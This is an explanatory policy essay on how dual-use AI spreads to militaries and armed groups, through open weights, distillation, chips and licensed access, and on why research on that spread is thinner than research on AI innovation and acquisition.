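# Research on the spread of dual-use AI, and why it lags behind research on AI innovation and acquisition

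## What counts as proliferation of dual-use AI

Dual-use AI serves both civilian and military or security purposes. The term covers AI models, the software around them, the chips that run them and the data used to train them. For example, a language model that answers letters for an insurer can also sort intelligence reports for an army, and software that lets a farmer's drone follow a tractor can help a military drone follow a truck. Private companies develop much of this technology for civilian markets, and it then spreads to armies, police forces, armed groups and criminals, at home and abroad. Proliferation is the spread of a security-relevant capability to more states or to non-state actors, and people who use the word usually regard that spread as a risk. The term comes from the debate over nuclear weapons, where its meaning was fairly clear, but it is much harder to agree on what should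 count as proliferation of AI.

ChatBIT, a Chinese language model for military use, shows the difficulty. Six researchers described it in June 2024, some of them from institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, Reuters, 2024) reports that they started from an early Llama 13B model, which the American company Meta lets the public download. They trained it further on 100,000 military dialogue records so that it could process intelligence and answer commanders' questions. Meta's licence forbids military use, and the company told Reuters that the PLA had no authorisation, but it has few ways to enforce the licence against people who already have the files.

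It is uncertain how good ChatBIT was. The team reported that it beat Vicuna-13B, another descendant of Llama, on two standard scores, according to *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, an analysis from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank. Those scores measure how closely an answer's wording matches a reference text, so they are weak evidence that the model would help an intelligence officer work better. Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, called the 100,000 records a drop in the ocean, though Meta had reasons to play the matter down. The researchers did not disclose whether ChatBIT entered service.

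Six words that people often use loosely pick out different parts of this story.

| Term | Meaning | In the ChatBIT case |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | The invention and first development of a technology | Meta's researchers create Llama; the Chinese team makes a smaller advance by adapting it |
| Transfer | One recorded passage of a technology from a supplier to a recipient, by sale, gift, theft or publication | Meta publishes the model and the team obtains a copy |
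| Acquisition | How a military or government obtains a technology, by building or buying it, usually for its own forces | Academy researchers build a military model on free foreign parts |
| Adoption | Putting an acquired technology into regular use, with the training and organisation this needs | Unknown |
| Diffusion | The spread of a technology among users, without judging whether the spread is harmful | Llama reaches Chinese universities, police researchers and arms makers |
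| Proliferation | The spread of a security-relevant capability to further states or non-state actors, usually seen as a risk | A foreign army's institutes gain a military tool, if ChatBIT works well enough to be one |

Research on acquisition normally looks for contracts or budget lines, but downloading a free model leaves neither. Research on adoption would need to establish whether staff officers use the program. The same facts may be called diffusion or proliferation, depending on how the observer judges them. For example, the Jamestown Foundation recounts that engineers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state arms maker, used Llama 2 in a simulation of radar jamming and reported reward scores about 25 to 31 percent higher. An advocate of open models could list this as one more use of a popular product, while a Pentagon planner would list it as proliferation and also want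 to know whether the gain holds outside a simulator.

### Two meanings of "dual use"

Export-control law, which restricts selling or sending listed goods, software and knowledge abroad, applies the term "dual use" to items with both civilian and military purposes. American export regulations use it for items that have civil applications as well as applications in terrorism, the military or weapons of mass destruction. *Double-edged tech*, a think-tank brief from the Centre for Future Generations, takes its civilian-and-military definition from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among 42 countries.

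Biologists came to use the phrase differently, for research that could bring benefit or harm, whether or not the military is involved. In 2004 the US National Research Council published a report, known as the Fink Report, on research that others could divert to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. In *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) compare the two definitions and choose the biologists' one for language models. They also note that it can easily become too broad. Kitchen knives, for example, account for at least half of knife crimes, yet it would be strange to hold the manufacturer responsible. One remedy they discuss is to reserve the label for technologies with a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm, through malice or negligence.

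Which of these meanings a researcher chooses changes what they count. In *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025) describe a fake audio clip that surfaced in the last days of Slovakia's 2023 election, in which a candidate seemed to discuss electoral fraud. They also describe criminals who used Anthropic's model Claude in ransomware operations to select which data to steal and set the ransom amounts. Both are harmful uses of a beneficial technology, and neither involves the military.

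Some civilian AI enters military use with its maker's consent. More than 1.7 million of the US Department of War's roughly three million personnel used its GenAI.mil platform in the first nine months, according to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*. The platform now includes a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI supplies for planning, logistics and paperwork. This counts as proliferation if the term covers any civilian technology that enters military use, but not if it covers only harm that the maker did not intend. DJI's civilian drones count under both definitions, because armies have flown them on a massive scale in Ukraine even though the Chinese company opposes any combat use of them.

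The civilian–military meaning is the more workable of the two for studying proliferation, if it also covers police and intelligence services. Outsiders can often establish who the user is, but their judgment of harm depends on whose side they take. The extortion gang still counts under this meaning, because intelligence services also break into networks. The Slovak clip is borderline, and careful researchers could disagree about whether it counts.

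### What can spread, and by which routes

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model and train it further, as the ChatBIT team did. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run.

Software is the code around the model, such as code that feeds it drone images or shows its answers to an analyst. It also includes tools for adapting models with less computing power, such as low-rank adaptation, which adds small matrices to a model's existing layers and trains only those.

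Chips are physical, which makes them easier to trace than weights, code or data, but tracing them still leaves gaps. The Decoder's *Deepseek emerges as key AI partner in China's military research* reports that Chinese military institutions have continued to use Nvidia's A100 chips, which the United States barred from export to China in 2022, and that 35 patent filings refer to them. HotNews.ro's *Câini roboți și roiuri de drone cu inteligență artificială* reports that Reuters, whose analysis produced that count, could not establish whether the chips had been exported before the ban.

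Recipients of dual-use AI often have to supply their own data. Chinese specialists complained that Llama's training text was general, with little on military affairs and too little in Chinese, so they collected their own material.

Skilled people have knowledge that isn't recorded in any file. William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Reuters that the best Chinese and American AI scientists collaborate too much for anyone to shut China out.

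Finished weapons can contain AI. In 2025 the Chinese state arms maker Norinco showed a military vehicle that used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and could carry out combat-support tasks by itself. A foreign army that bought such a vehicle could use its AI without learning how to make it.

Dual-use AI can spread through sale, open release, theft, copying or licensed access. Sale is the most familiar route, as when a firm sells a face-recognition system to a foreign police force, and the deal usually leaves some written record. Open release lets anyone take a model, though developers differ in how much they release, and Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* treats openness as a matter of degree. Someone who steals a closed model's weights gets much the same thing as someone who downloads an open model. Copying means rebuilding an ability from published methods and standard tools, without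 the original. Grinbaum and Adomaitis compare its effect to that of a public registry of standard biological parts, which gave amateurs access to synthetic biology. With licensed access, the provider keeps the weights on its own servers and sells their use, so it can monitor customers and cut them off.

Distillation, the route least familiar to outsiders, means training a model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of a stronger model so that it gains part of the stronger model's ability. The technique is common in industry, and the dispute is over doing it without permission. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents that used outputs of American models in this way. The Citizen's *Chinese military researchers use US AI models to develop defence systems*, a reworded version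 of the same report, gives the example of PLA Unit 96941, which works on intelligence and cyber warfare. Its researchers could not let a foreign commercial model handle classified material directly, so they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code, trained a Chinese model on the summaries, and could then run that model entirely inside military networks.

The example combines access to a foreign service, distillation and a domestic model, so classifying it under one route would leave out part of what happened. It also shows that a provider has limited control over who uses its models. Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China, yet researchers at the North University of China generated training data with one of its models. Trevor Koverko, co-founder of the data company Sapien, told Reuters that a distilled model gains only selected abilities and does not make its owner independent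 of frontier models, the most capable models at a given date.

### Further states, non-state actors and stronger holders

Most people take "proliferation" to mean spread to more states, where a government gets a capability from abroad that it didn't have before. A country with no AI industry whose army adapted a downloaded model would be a clear case. ChatBIT is a less clear one, because China already had strong AI laboratories of its own when the academy's team started using Llama.

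Spread to non-state actors includes spread to criminals, companies and individuals, as well as to non-state armed groups (organised groups that use force and are not part of a state's forces). Pacific Forum's *The Pilot*, a series of policy briefs, makes the common argument that only wealthy governments can afford fighter aircraft or nuclear weapons, while much AI is open-source and within reach of small groups. This argument is persuasive for running or adapting a model that someone else has trained, but much less so for training a frontier model, which takes thousands of advanced chips in a large data centre.

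Proliferation can also occur when existing holders become more capable, which scholars of nuclear weapons call vertical proliferation. They call the arrival of new holders horizontal proliferation. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, a PLA unit in Anhui Province issued a notice in March 2025 seeking a cyber range, a practice ground for attacking and defending networks, and required that it work with DeepSeek and other large models. The army already had cyber units and DeepSeek is Chinese, so the purchase would neither move that model across a border nor add to a count of countries with military AI, although it could make the unit considerably more dangerous. The notice does not show whether anyone delivered the range.

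### Why there is no equivalent of a nuclear test

A nuclear test happens on a specific date, and seismologists abroad can detect it if the explosion is large enough. Afterwards, few people dispute that the state has a working device. Tests are an imperfect marker of proliferation, since most analysts believe that Israel has nuclear weapons although it has never acknowledged a test. But a bomb also needs fissile material, which has few other uses at the purity a bomb requires, and states can cooperate to track it.

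There is no such event for a general-purpose technology, which, like electricity, has uses across the whole economy. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey 2024) explains why this is true of foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many different tasks. Hickey follows a model from its inputs to its deployment and asks at each stage whether a rival state could tell civilian from military work. Both kinds of work use the same data, algorithms and computing power, and a computer cluster that runs climate models can also run simulations for war planners. A trained model that helps doctors with diagnosis could also help medics with triage on a battlefield. Developers then build an application around the model, and a customer-service chatbot is similar to a tool for intelligence analysis. Differences can begin to show when a military deploys the model, because the military has to connect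 it to its hardware, test it and fit it to older systems. The more this conversion costs and the longer it takes, the more likely others are to notice, but Hickey argues that general models make conversion cheap.

He worked at OpenAI, which sells such models, and he argues from examples without measuring any conversion costs. He also concedes that computing power is the most promising input for telling the two kinds of work apart. Still, his reasoning about purpose also applies to dates. Meta released the first Llama in February 2023. The academy's team obtained its copy on a later, unpublished date, described ChatBIT in June 2024, and may have since given it to a working unit. Any of these could count as the date when the PLA "got" a military language model. But the download alone brought no military skill, and the paper doesn't prove that anyone used the model. Even an agreed date would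 reveal little about a holder's later abilities, which can grow without further transfer because developers keep training models after deployment.

Analysts can still draw a line by convention, such as a certain number of advanced chips or a certain score on a test. But the Centre for Future Generations notes that several American universities have announced that they hold 100 to 300 of Nvidia's H100 chips for academic research, which does not in itself cause concern. Analysts would have to revise a test-score threshold whenever the models improve. Capability is still a matter of degree, so researchers have to measure how much a given army or group can do, at which tasks and how reliably, for a great many possible holders.

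Innovation and acquisition are easier to study than proliferation because they leave more evidence. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* draws on 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. By contrast, when the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research published *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence* in 2025, it was only starting a project to map the pathways by which malicious actors could obtain AI. Comparisons like this underlie the claim that there is less empirical work on the proliferation of dual-use AI than on its innovation and acquisition, though two examples cannot establish it.

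## How research on proliferation compares with research on innovation and acquisition

Research on proliferation is thinner and more scattered than research on innovation or acquisition, although some of it is hard to find because researchers use other terms for the subject. Innovation researchers have annual counts that go back more than a decade. People who study acquisition have contract records, comparisons between countries and accounts from insiders.

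### What innovation researchers can count

The best-known collection of numbers is Stanford University's AI Index. Every year its staff publish the number of AI papers and patents, the number of notable models released by each country's organisations, and the amount of private investment in AI companies. The 2025 edition lists 40 notable models from American organisations in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe. Private AI investment that year was $109.1 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China. Patent offices worldwide granted 3,833 AI patents in 2010 and 122,511 in 2023.

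The model count relies on a list maintained by the research group Epoch AI, and deciding which models are notable enough to include takes judgment. A patent count gives a trivial claim the same weight as an important one. The series also cover AI as a whole, so they don't separate out dual-use AI. A new image-recognition model adds one to the total whether it is used in a supermarket or a missile. Still, a researcher can find out how far China trailed the United States in notable models in 2024, check how Stanford's staff arrived at the figure, and repeat the comparison the following year.

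### Contracts and country studies

Much research on acquisition tracks spending. CSET, the Georgetown centre that counted 2,857 Chinese military contract notices, had already done a smaller study of the same kind. For *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy searched about 66,000 purchasing records that PLA units and state-owned arms companies published in 2020. They found 343 contracts for AI equipment, sorted them by purpose, and estimated that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI.

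The earlier study's count of 343 covers only equipment in a single year, while the later study's 2,857 covers AI-related awards of all kinds over two years, so the two figures don't show that Chinese military buying of AI grew eightfold. Both teams could also see only what the PLA chose to publish, which leaves out secret purchases. These are ordinary data problems, and a third team could work around some of them by applying the same search rules to every year.

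The Defense AI Observatory, at Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg, studies military AI country by country. Heiko Borchert, Torben Schütz and Joseph Verbovszky edited 25 of these case studies into a book, *The Very Long Game* (2024). The contributors all answer the same questions about how a country's armed forces think about AI, how they develop, organise, fund and field it, and how they train people to use it. This lets readers compare a large military with a small one, though the answers are descriptive and depend on what each government discloses. Because each chapter covers one country's own forces, a sale of military AI between countries tends to appear as background in the buyer's chapter, and nobody adds up the sales.

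### Inside the US military

Contract records don't show what happens after a contract is signed. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) examines this for the U.S. military, which has plenty of money and explicit orders to become "AI-first". Jake Steckler, a research scholar at the AI governance organisation GovAI and a former Army aviation officer, draws on his own service and on interviews with people in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian armed forces, defence companies and universities. He uses "diffusion" to mean the spread of AI within one country's military, which most other scholars would call adoption.

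He sorts the obstacles into eight overlapping groups: technical problems, cultural inertia, bureaucratic processes, political obstacles, industrial challenges, testing requirements, difficulty integrating new systems, and oversight. He works through them using the example of an autonomous drone, which must navigate and make decisions on board without a pilot.

The technical obstacles alone are considerable. A small drone can carry only a small computer, and the best object-detection models that run on such computers perform roughly 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions. Training data is also scarce. The robotaxi company Waymo has a dataset of more than 500,000 hours of driving in the places where its cars will operate, and no military has anything similar for a battlefield it has not yet fought on. The manager of one Army AI project said in 2024 that the service's data was scattered,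 unlabelled and in "pretty tough shape". In the war in Ukraine, which many commentators treat as the first AI war, Steckler finds that every unmanned system still needs at least one human pilot. The main changes there have been in scale and price. A Ukrainian firm, The Fourth Law, supplies AI guidance modules for $300 a drone.

Steckler's account of military culture is the part an outsider would have had most trouble writing. In Iraq in 2006, the Army paired Apache attack helicopters with drones, and the colonel in charge recalled that mission success rose from 80 percent to as much as 95 percent. From 2014 the Army tried teaming Apaches with another drone, the Shadow, but only as a stopgap while it retired an ageing scout helicopter. Units soon found the Shadow unreliable and began leaving it behind when they deployed. The Army still kept the programme going until 2025, at a cost of hundreds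 of millions of dollars, and was publishing papers in its favour months after announcing its end. In 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the pairing.

This is a problem for research that measures acquisition from official documents. A researcher who counted contracts, deployments, awards and white papers would have recorded the Apache–Shadow team as a success, because the Army rewarded people who reported success. If documents can mislead researchers about a military as open as the American one, PLA notices deserve at least as much suspicion.

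When a government sets a numerical target, researchers can measure its progress, as they did with the Replicator Initiative. In 2023 the Biden administration promised several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, but by the August 2025 deadline the Pentagon had received only hundreds. Most were Switchblades, flying munitions that cost about $100,000 each, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000. Two officials from the programme told Steckler that bureaucracy was largely to blame. Replicator had no budget line of its own, so its money came through the Army, Navy and other services, which insisted on using their existing contracts. A committee of the services chose the aircraft, and separate offices then managed the Switchblade's aircraft and its munition.

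AI has moved faster in software than in drones. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies for finding and processing targets, went from processing fewer than a hundred targets a day to 1,000 with computer vision, and to 5,000 after Anthropic's Claude was added, according to an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war in Iran, or about 340 a day. If both sets of figures are right, target processing no longer limited the campaign. That fits Steckler's view that faster targeting has neither brought strategic success in Iran nor changed how the United States fights.

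It is unclear how far the study generalises. Steckler thinks the obstacles he found for drones will hold for other military AI, but he also says autonomous drones are among the hardest cases, which is a reason to doubt that. Software can spread through a bureaucracy quickly, as the 1.7 million users of the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform suggest. Steckler would probably reply, reasonably, that many people drafting memos with a chatbot have not transformed anything. His interviews are good evidence of how an obstacle works but weaker evidence of how common it is, since people who agree to talk about a failed programme often have a view about who was to blame.

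Steckler notes that both Russian and Ukrainian drones have carried Nvidia's Jetson processors, small computers made for running AI on a device, and that Russia has obtained them through grey-market suppliers. His subject is the American military, so he reasonably gives this only one sentence. A proliferation researcher would also want to know who sold the chips, how many reached Russia, through which countries, and whether the supply shrank when governments tried to stop it.

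He also notes that many people "have written exhaustively about select impediments to military innovation". In an official Army history of attempts to reform American weapons buying between 1960 and 2009, the author similarly observed that many notable studies had reached the same general findings and made similar recommendations. Research on the spread of AI to other armies and armed groups has produced far too few studies for such repetition.

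### Who says that proliferation is neglected

When the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) announced its project on AI proliferation in August 2025, it described the risks as "relatively underexplored" and added that people often reduced them to one scenario, in which non-state groups obtain autonomous weapons. Governments negotiating over autonomous weapons had already included the risk of terrorists acquiring them in a set of principles in 2019, and the UN General Assembly expressed concern about AI reaching non-state actors in a December 2024 resolution. But these mentions did not explain how the technology would reach such groups.

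UNIDIR planned the work in two phases. In the first, from 2025 to 2026, its researchers would break down the AI supply chain into software, hardware, data and skilled people, and look for points where somebody could divert or misuse each. They would then do two case studies, one on converting commercial drones and other unmanned vehicles for combat, and one on malicious uses of language models, with a focus on open-source ones. They chose two because the factors that help drones spread do not always help language models spread. In the second phase, during 2026, they would examine whether export controls and other existing agreements could slow proliferation, and write recommendations for governments and industry.

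The project appears to have published little so far. UNIDIR's publication lists for 30 January to 25 March and early June to 14 September 2026 include no title that belongs to it. They do include six publications with AI or autonomous weapons in their titles, on topics such as governance, legal scenarios and the combination of AI with quantum computing. The lists do not cover the project's first months or the spring of 2026, so something may have appeared then. Interim findings may also be in a publication with a different title.

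UNIDIR's later work addresses both the adoption of AI and its misuse. In October 2026 the institute published *Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI in Security* (2026), which helps states plan their own use of AI and so belongs with research on adoption. The same week, its director, Robin Geiss, announced an initiative on the misuse of AI by armed groups. According to Boston 25 News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI*, an Associated Press story, he said these groups already use AI to plan, carry out and supply operations. The story does not mention the 2025 project, so it is unclear whether the initiative continues it. UNIDIR also opened a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security in 2026, and its list of responsibilities begins with peace operations and crisis management and ends with counter-proliferation.

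Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) make a different complaint in *Mind the Gap*. They argue that discussions of the dual use of foundation models focus almost entirely on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and so overlook intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance, where armies now use AI. Khlaaf and Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, and Whittaker runs the messaging service Signal.

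President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 if trained mainly on biological data, on the assumption that more computing brings more dangerous abilities. Khlaaf and colleagues object that almost no model then in existence exceeded the threshold, that other developers had matched large models with far less computing, and that a small model built for one military task would always fall far below it. They also see little point in keeping model weights secret, since an outsider can copy much of a model's behaviour by distillation. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the objection to computing thresholds still applies to other laws that use them, including the European Union's AI Act.

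They would look at training data instead. Commercial models learn from text and images that contain much personal information, and information that helps an advertiser find a customer can help an army find a person. In their view, commercial models therefore link personal data to target lists. They conclude that developers may have to remove personal data from training sets and militaries may have to keep their systems separate from commercial models.

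The evidence for the last part is suggestive at best. Their most serious examples are Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, systems that Israel used to choose targets in Gaza, but they acknowledge that none is a foundation model. For foundation models, they rely on proposals and sales pitches to the Pentagon, such as a suggestion that images from OpenAI's DALL-E could train military computers to see a battlefield better. These show what American contractors hoped to sell, not that a foreign army gained the ability to find targets from a commercial model. The Chinese papers that Reuters reviewed in 2026 come closer, because the researchers used American models' outputs to train military systems.

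This paper is also difficult to use as evidence that proliferation is neglected. It argues that the debate over chemical and biological weapons has grown too large, but that debate is itself about proliferation, since the fear is that a chatbot will pass on knowledge that only a few specialists used to have. The paper identifies an imbalance within research on proliferation. People have paid close attention to AI that might spread other weapons, and much less to the spread of AI that is itself of military use.

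Arms-control diplomats also seem to have fixated on one kind of threat. According to the 2026 yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, governments long discussed military AI in terms of autonomous weapons, and interest in military AI more broadly began to grow in 2023. Because diplomats worried about autonomous weapons and another community worried about engineered viruses, neither had much reason to study how ordinary language models or face-recognition programs reach second-rank armies or police forces.

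All of this is expert judgement. UNIDIR gave no count of publications when it called the risks underexplored, and Khlaaf and colleagues argue from the content of policies. UNIDIR was also announcing a project to fill the gap it described, which gave it an interest in the gap being large. That is no reason to think UNIDIR was wrong, but its statement can't support a numerical estimate of the imbalance.

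### Work under other names

Scholars of adoption also think their subject is neglected. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, uses the term "innovation fallacy" for judging a country's prospects by what it invents, when its ability to spread inventions through its economy and armed forces matters more. Steckler builds on this idea and also considers the existing work on military change too piecemeal, because few authors look at more than one kind of obstacle. If they are right, invention gets too much attention, while adoption and proliferation both get too little. The evidence that research on proliferation lags behind research on innovation is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it lags behind research on acquisition.

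Research on spread also existed well before 2025. *Cascading chaos* (Kreps and Li, 2022), published by the Brookings Institution, describes two ways non-state groups can get AI for fighting. They can build it with commercial products and free instructions, such as online videos on making an automated gun turret with a hobbyist's computer and 3D-printed parts, or they can get systems that a state has developed and exported. Kreps and Li thought both routes were harder to control than nuclear technology. Their evidence was uneven. They cited 440 cases of non-state actors using drones, but drones can drop grenades without AI, and for AI itself they mostly reasoned from what states were doing.

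Some research on proliferation comes from programmes unrelated to AI. In January 2026 UNIDIR's conventional arms programme published *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Bata and Figueiredo, 2026), which traces the "adoption and diffusion" of drones among armed groups in Myanmar. It attributes the speed of this spread to the supply of commercial parts, freely available knowledge, informal networks that share designs, and improvised workshops. The study overlaps heavily with the first case study UNIDIR had planned for its AI project, but a reader looking only for AI research would miss it. SIPRI likewise covers the spread of armed drones in a yearbook chapter on missiles, where the move towards platforms with built-in AI is one trend among several. According to the chapter, the Wassenaar Arrangement and similar agreements cover only part of the threat. Terrorism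 researchers have also begun to gather field evidence on language models. One interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram for Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*.

Counting publications by theme would be the obvious way to compare research on proliferation with research on innovation and acquisition, but the vocabulary makes this harder than it sounds, as a few of the works above show.

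| Work | The authors' word | What spreads, and to whom | Closest stricter term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steckler | Diffusion | AI, through the units of one military | Adoption |
| Kreps and Li | Diffusion, proliferation | Commercial and exported AI, to non-state actors | Proliferation |
| Bata and Figueiredo | Adoption and diffusion | Drones, many presumably without AI, to armed groups in Myanmar | Proliferation of a neighbouring technology |
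| Khlaaf and colleagues | Covert proliferation | Surveillance and targeting ability, through commercial models | Proliferation |
| SIPRI (2025), by Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink | Misuse | Civilian AI, to people who use it for influence operations, cyberattacks or weapons | Proliferation, in part |

A search for "AI diffusion" would put Steckler's study in the wrong category. A search for "AI proliferation" would probably miss the Myanmar study and might miss the SIPRI report, which treats its subject as a matter of responsible innovation. Adding "arms transfers" and "export controls" would recover some of the missing work, but would also return many works on rifles and machine tools. At least two people would have to read the works and sort them independently, because the drone studies in particular could fit either category, and moving them from one to the other might change the size of the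 gap considerably.

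## Why proliferation is harder to observe

Inventing or buying a technology tends to create public records, while receiving one often doesn't. Inventors have to describe their inventions to get patents, scientists have to publish to build careers, and ministries have to tell firms what they need if they want them to compete for a contract. Someone who receives a model, a shipment of chips or a trained engineer has no comparable reason to announce it.

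ChatBIT is an exception because its makers work at institutes that expect them to publish. Outsiders learned of it largely from their papers, as The Japan Times (2024) reported. A staff section in another army that downloaded the same Llama model to sort its reports would have had nothing to publish. Papers are therefore much more likely to reveal recipients who do research than ordinary units, police forces or armed groups, and they cannot be used to estimate how many of these other recipients there are.

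### Copies that nobody counts

In 2025 the United States delivered six F-15 fighters to Qatar. Each aircraft is in one place at a time and needs a runway, spare parts and trained crews, so outsiders have several chances to notice it. Copying a model's weights is harder to notice because the original stays where it was. The copy has no serial number and does not go through customs, and its holder can pass it on without the developer finding out.

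In *AI and International Security*, a report for UNIDIR, Puscas writes that AI software is hard to keep from hostile states and groups because people can repurpose it at minimal cost once someone has developed it. She is writing about prevention, but a supplier who cannot stop copies usually cannot list them either. Her report also shows how researchers work when they have few cases. She interviewed seven experts and sorted the risks of AI into a taxonomy. Her chapter on proliferation explains what AI could make easier, such as designing toxic molecules or writing malicious code, but does not trace any particular transfer. She acknowledges that some of the worst scenarios remain partly speculative.

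### Civilian and military uses that look alike

Even an observer who finds a transfer may be unable to tell what it is for. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) gives the most careful account of this problem, although its subject is arms-control treaties. It argues that states' success in limiting a weapon depends partly on distinguishability, meaning how easily an observer can tell whether a state is pursuing a military or a civilian activity. Vaynman and Volpe judge distinguishability by four attributes. The last column below extends their scheme to language models, which they did not assess.

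| Attribute | Where the two uses differ | Where they look the same | A language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical characteristics | Warships carry heavy armour and large guns | Some lethal microbes also have peaceful uses, and all are microscopic | A file of numbers in both cases |
| Development | Shipyards build warships to special designs and mass-produce merchant ships | One plant can enrich uranium for reactors or for bombs | One training run can serve both, with some military training added later |
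| Deployment | Armies put missiles in underground silos, while space rockets stand on open launch pads | A spacecraft can approach a satellite to repair it or to sabotage it | Both can run on ordinary servers |
| Speed of conversion | Some production lines take so long to convert that other states notice | A state with a stock of fissile material can move quickly towards a bomb | New instructions may be enough |

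The difficulty of telling a technology's military uses from its civilian ones can change over time. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a freeze on ballistic missiles. American intelligence had reported two years earlier that the Soviet space and military programmes used the same boosters and launch sites, so Washington asked to inspect both, and Moscow refused. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union was putting its missiles in hardened silos, while its space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known sites. American analysts could now tell them apart, and Washington stopped demanding inspections. Vaynman and Volpe argue that better spy satellites had little to do with this, citing a 1971 intelligence estimate that stressed the differences between the rockets themselves. By contrast, they rate military and civilian drones as easy to distinguish until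 2006 and hard to distinguish afterwards, when small commercial models spread.

Vaynman and Volpe add a measure they call integration, which is how widely a technology is used across an army and an economy. The more integrated a technology is, the more a country risks by allowing inspections. An inspector at a nuclear power plant learns little about the rest of a country's forces, whereas an inspector at a drone factory may learn trade secrets and how the country would produce other drones in wartime. Technologies that are widely used and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart fall into what they call a dead zone for arms control. Their examples are cyber weapons, recent drones, space technology since 1970, motor vehicles and modern biotechnology. Of these, only biotechnology has a treaty, and that treaty has no verification protocol. They expect AI to fall into the dead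 zone too.

This probably applies to research too, though that is an inference. An academic who wants to know whether a ministry uses a model for planning or payroll faces the same detection problem as a treaty inspector, but has no satellites or right of entry. A government that keeps inspectors out because they might learn about other programmes is unlikely to admit academics.

The evidence for the treaty argument comes from a study of 24 technologies in 29 historical episodes. It reports strong support for its theory in 23, but the researchers made those judgements themselves. For motor vehicles, the study records no attempt at a treaty, which might only mean that nobody wanted one. The 24 technologies don't include AI, and the selection rules exclude technologies that merely improve other weapons, such as electricity, which AI rather resembles. The study's forecast about AI, made in its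 conclusion, extrapolates from the other cases.

Puscas's account of loitering munitions, which circle an area before striking, supports the forecast, at least for weapons. These munitions are gaining autonomous functions, some of which remain latent for now. If software disables a function, a later update could enable it without changing how the munition looks in a photograph.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments focus more on how states behave than on what they possess. A researcher could similarly record uses of AI instead of trying to list every holder. The drawback, which Vaynman and Volpe accept for treaties, is that observers learn of a capability only after someone has used it.

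### Reasons to keep quiet

Buyers and sellers both have motives for secrecy, but not always at the same time. When Serbian officials announced a new video-surveillance system for Belgrade, with the Chinese company Huawei as the main partner, the Serbian digital-rights group SHARE Foundation asked the interior ministry for the documents. The ministry replied that all the procurement papers were confidential, according to the group's *New surveillance cameras in Belgrade*. Meanwhile Huawei, presumably to attract more customers, had put a detailed case study of the project on its own website. Huawei's page disappeared soon after the group published what it had found there, according to a 30 March 2019 update to SHARE Foundation's *Huawei knows everything about cameras in Belgrade* (2019). Researchers could see this transfer because the seller was advertising it, and they had only a short time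 to save the page.

A supplier may also keep a transfer secret because it fears breaking an export law. A recipient may want to hide it if it is breaching a licence, as the ChatBIT team was. Armies have long kept their capabilities secret because an enemy who knows about them can prepare.

Nuclear history suggests that observers miss some kinds of proliferation more often than others. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, recall that international inspectors largely missed Iraq's clandestine programme before 1991, although nuclear technology was the most closely monitored in the world. They draw on the political scientist Vipin Narang, who distinguishes states that hide a weapons programme from states that hedge by building up ability under cover of a legal civilian programme. States are more likely to hide when they expect to avoid detection,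 so the missed cases are concentrated where monitoring is weakest. Hedging with AI would be easy because most governments want a civilian AI industry anyway.

Allison and Herzog also point out that nuclear monitoring has improved in bursts, each after a failure. The discovery in Iraq led to inspectors getting wider powers. The exposure of A.Q. Khan's smuggling network pushed analysts to combine trade and shipping data. No international agency inspects AI, so there would be no inspectorate to reform after a comparable scandal.

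### How uneven detection distorts a count

Missing data are a bigger problem when observers miss a larger share of transfers in some states than in others. Suppose that suppliers make 100 transfers of military AI in a year, 50 to open states, where journalists and parliaments can ask questions, and 50 to closed ones. If researchers find 80 percent of the transfers to open states and 40 percent of those to closed states, their data will show 40 transfers to open states and 20 to closed ones. A reader would conclude that open states receive twice as many transfers, when both groups receive the same number. Adding more years of data collected with the same methods would leave the ratio at about two to one, but the larger data set would look more convincing.

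If the researchers knew their detection rates, they could correct the figures by dividing 40 by 0.8 and 20 by 0.4, which gives 50 in each case. But they have to estimate the rates, and if they guessed that they were finding only 25 percent of the transfers to closed states, they would calculate 80 transfers instead of 50.

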